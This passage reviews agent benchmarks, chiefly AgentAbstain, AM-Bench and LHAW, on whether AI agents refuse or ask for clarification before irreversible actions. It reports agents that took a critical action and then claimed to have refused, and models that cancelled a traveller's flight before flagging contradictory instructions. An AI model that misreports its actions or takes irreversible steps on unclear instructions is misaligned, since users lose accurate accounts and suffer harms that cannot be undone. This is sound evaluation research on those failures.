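A question helps only if the agent asks it before doing something it can't undo. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is safe to carry out, and the other is identical except for one change that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a detail missing from the instruction or a tool that fails halfway through. To pass, the agent must complete the first task and refuse or ask for clarification on the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

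Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting both halves right in 59.5 percent of pairs. The average was 45.7 percent. The models averaged 80.6 percent at completing tasks and 59.1 percent at stopping. Their scores ranged from 34.2 to 69.4 percent on pairs in which the instruction omitted a necessary detail, and from 19.2 to 53.3 percent on pairs in which the requested action was ambiguous.

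In 17.8 percent of the tasks where they should have stopped, agents avoided the critical action but didn't refuse or ask. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the user gets neither the result nor an explanation. In 19.7 percent, agents went ahead as if nothing was wrong. In another 2.6 percent, they took the critical action and then claimed to have refused. Some agents discovered the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An office agent could similarly cancel Thursday's delivery to get a better price and then find that the cheaper shop had sold out.

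When the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after a tool had shown it to the agent, so better information wouldn't have prevented them. Like Ji and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that agents were no more careful when more was at stake. Agents stopped correctly in 58.5 percent of tasks that would have changed something and 61.8 percent of tasks that asked only for a report.

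Newer models weren't always better at stopping. Later Claude and Gemini models improved at it, while later models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at completing tasks and worse at stopping. General progress alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, and developers' training choices may matter a good deal. Each model attempted each task only once. An automated process generated the tasks, though three human annotators judged 94 to 98 percent of a sample well designed.

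### Where the tests disagree

The rate at which agents ask for clarification varies widely between tests. In *AM-Bench*, agents asked in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of incomplete tasks on average in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6 percent in the fourth, NullClaw. In *LHAW*, GPT-5.2 asked in more than 80 percent of runs on every benchmark. Some of this gap is probably because *LHAW* gives agents a tool for asking questions. Ji and colleagues conjecture that such a tool explains why Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own harness as in OpenCode.

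Ji and colleagues also concluded that the tendency to ask for clarification depends mainly on the model, because Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both harnesses they tried. However, they tried only two models in more than one harness. *AM-Bench* found that asking varied more between harnesses than between models, but one harness, NullClaw, accounts for most of that variation. Neither result is strong enough for an office to decide whether to change the model or the harness first.

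Studies also disagree about whether vague information is worse than missing information. In *AM-Bench*, agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was vague. *LHAW* reports that vague wording can be especially harmful, because a phrase like "the file" often leads an agent to a confident wrong guess, whereas a complete omission may prompt it to ask. The two findings are more consistent when someone answers the agent's questions. In that case, *AM-Bench* estimates that agents with no goal do better than agents with a vague one (36.6 versus 31.6 percent).

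None of these tests covers the most recent models. *AM-Bench* used GPT-6 Astra to polish the paper but didn't test it, and the other results come from even older models. Model families differed in *AgentAbstain*, so it is risky to assume that newer models ask more or less often.

The findings conflict most over constraints. In *AM-Bench*, answering the agents' questions would have added only about 3 points to their success when the constraints were missing. On the *LHAW* benchmark of tool-use tasks, the ability to ask added between 29 and 45 points, depending on the model. But *AM-Bench* uses "constraint" to mean what the agent is permitted to do, while in *LHAW* the term also covers thresholds, filters and methods. For example, one *LHAW* request asks for the "top" customers without saying whether to rank them by revenue or number of purchases. "The best way to obtain paperclips" leaves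 out the standard for comparison in the same way. An agent has a reason to ask for that standard because it can't rank the customers without it, whereas it can open a cupboard and continue its task without knowing whether it may use the cupboard.
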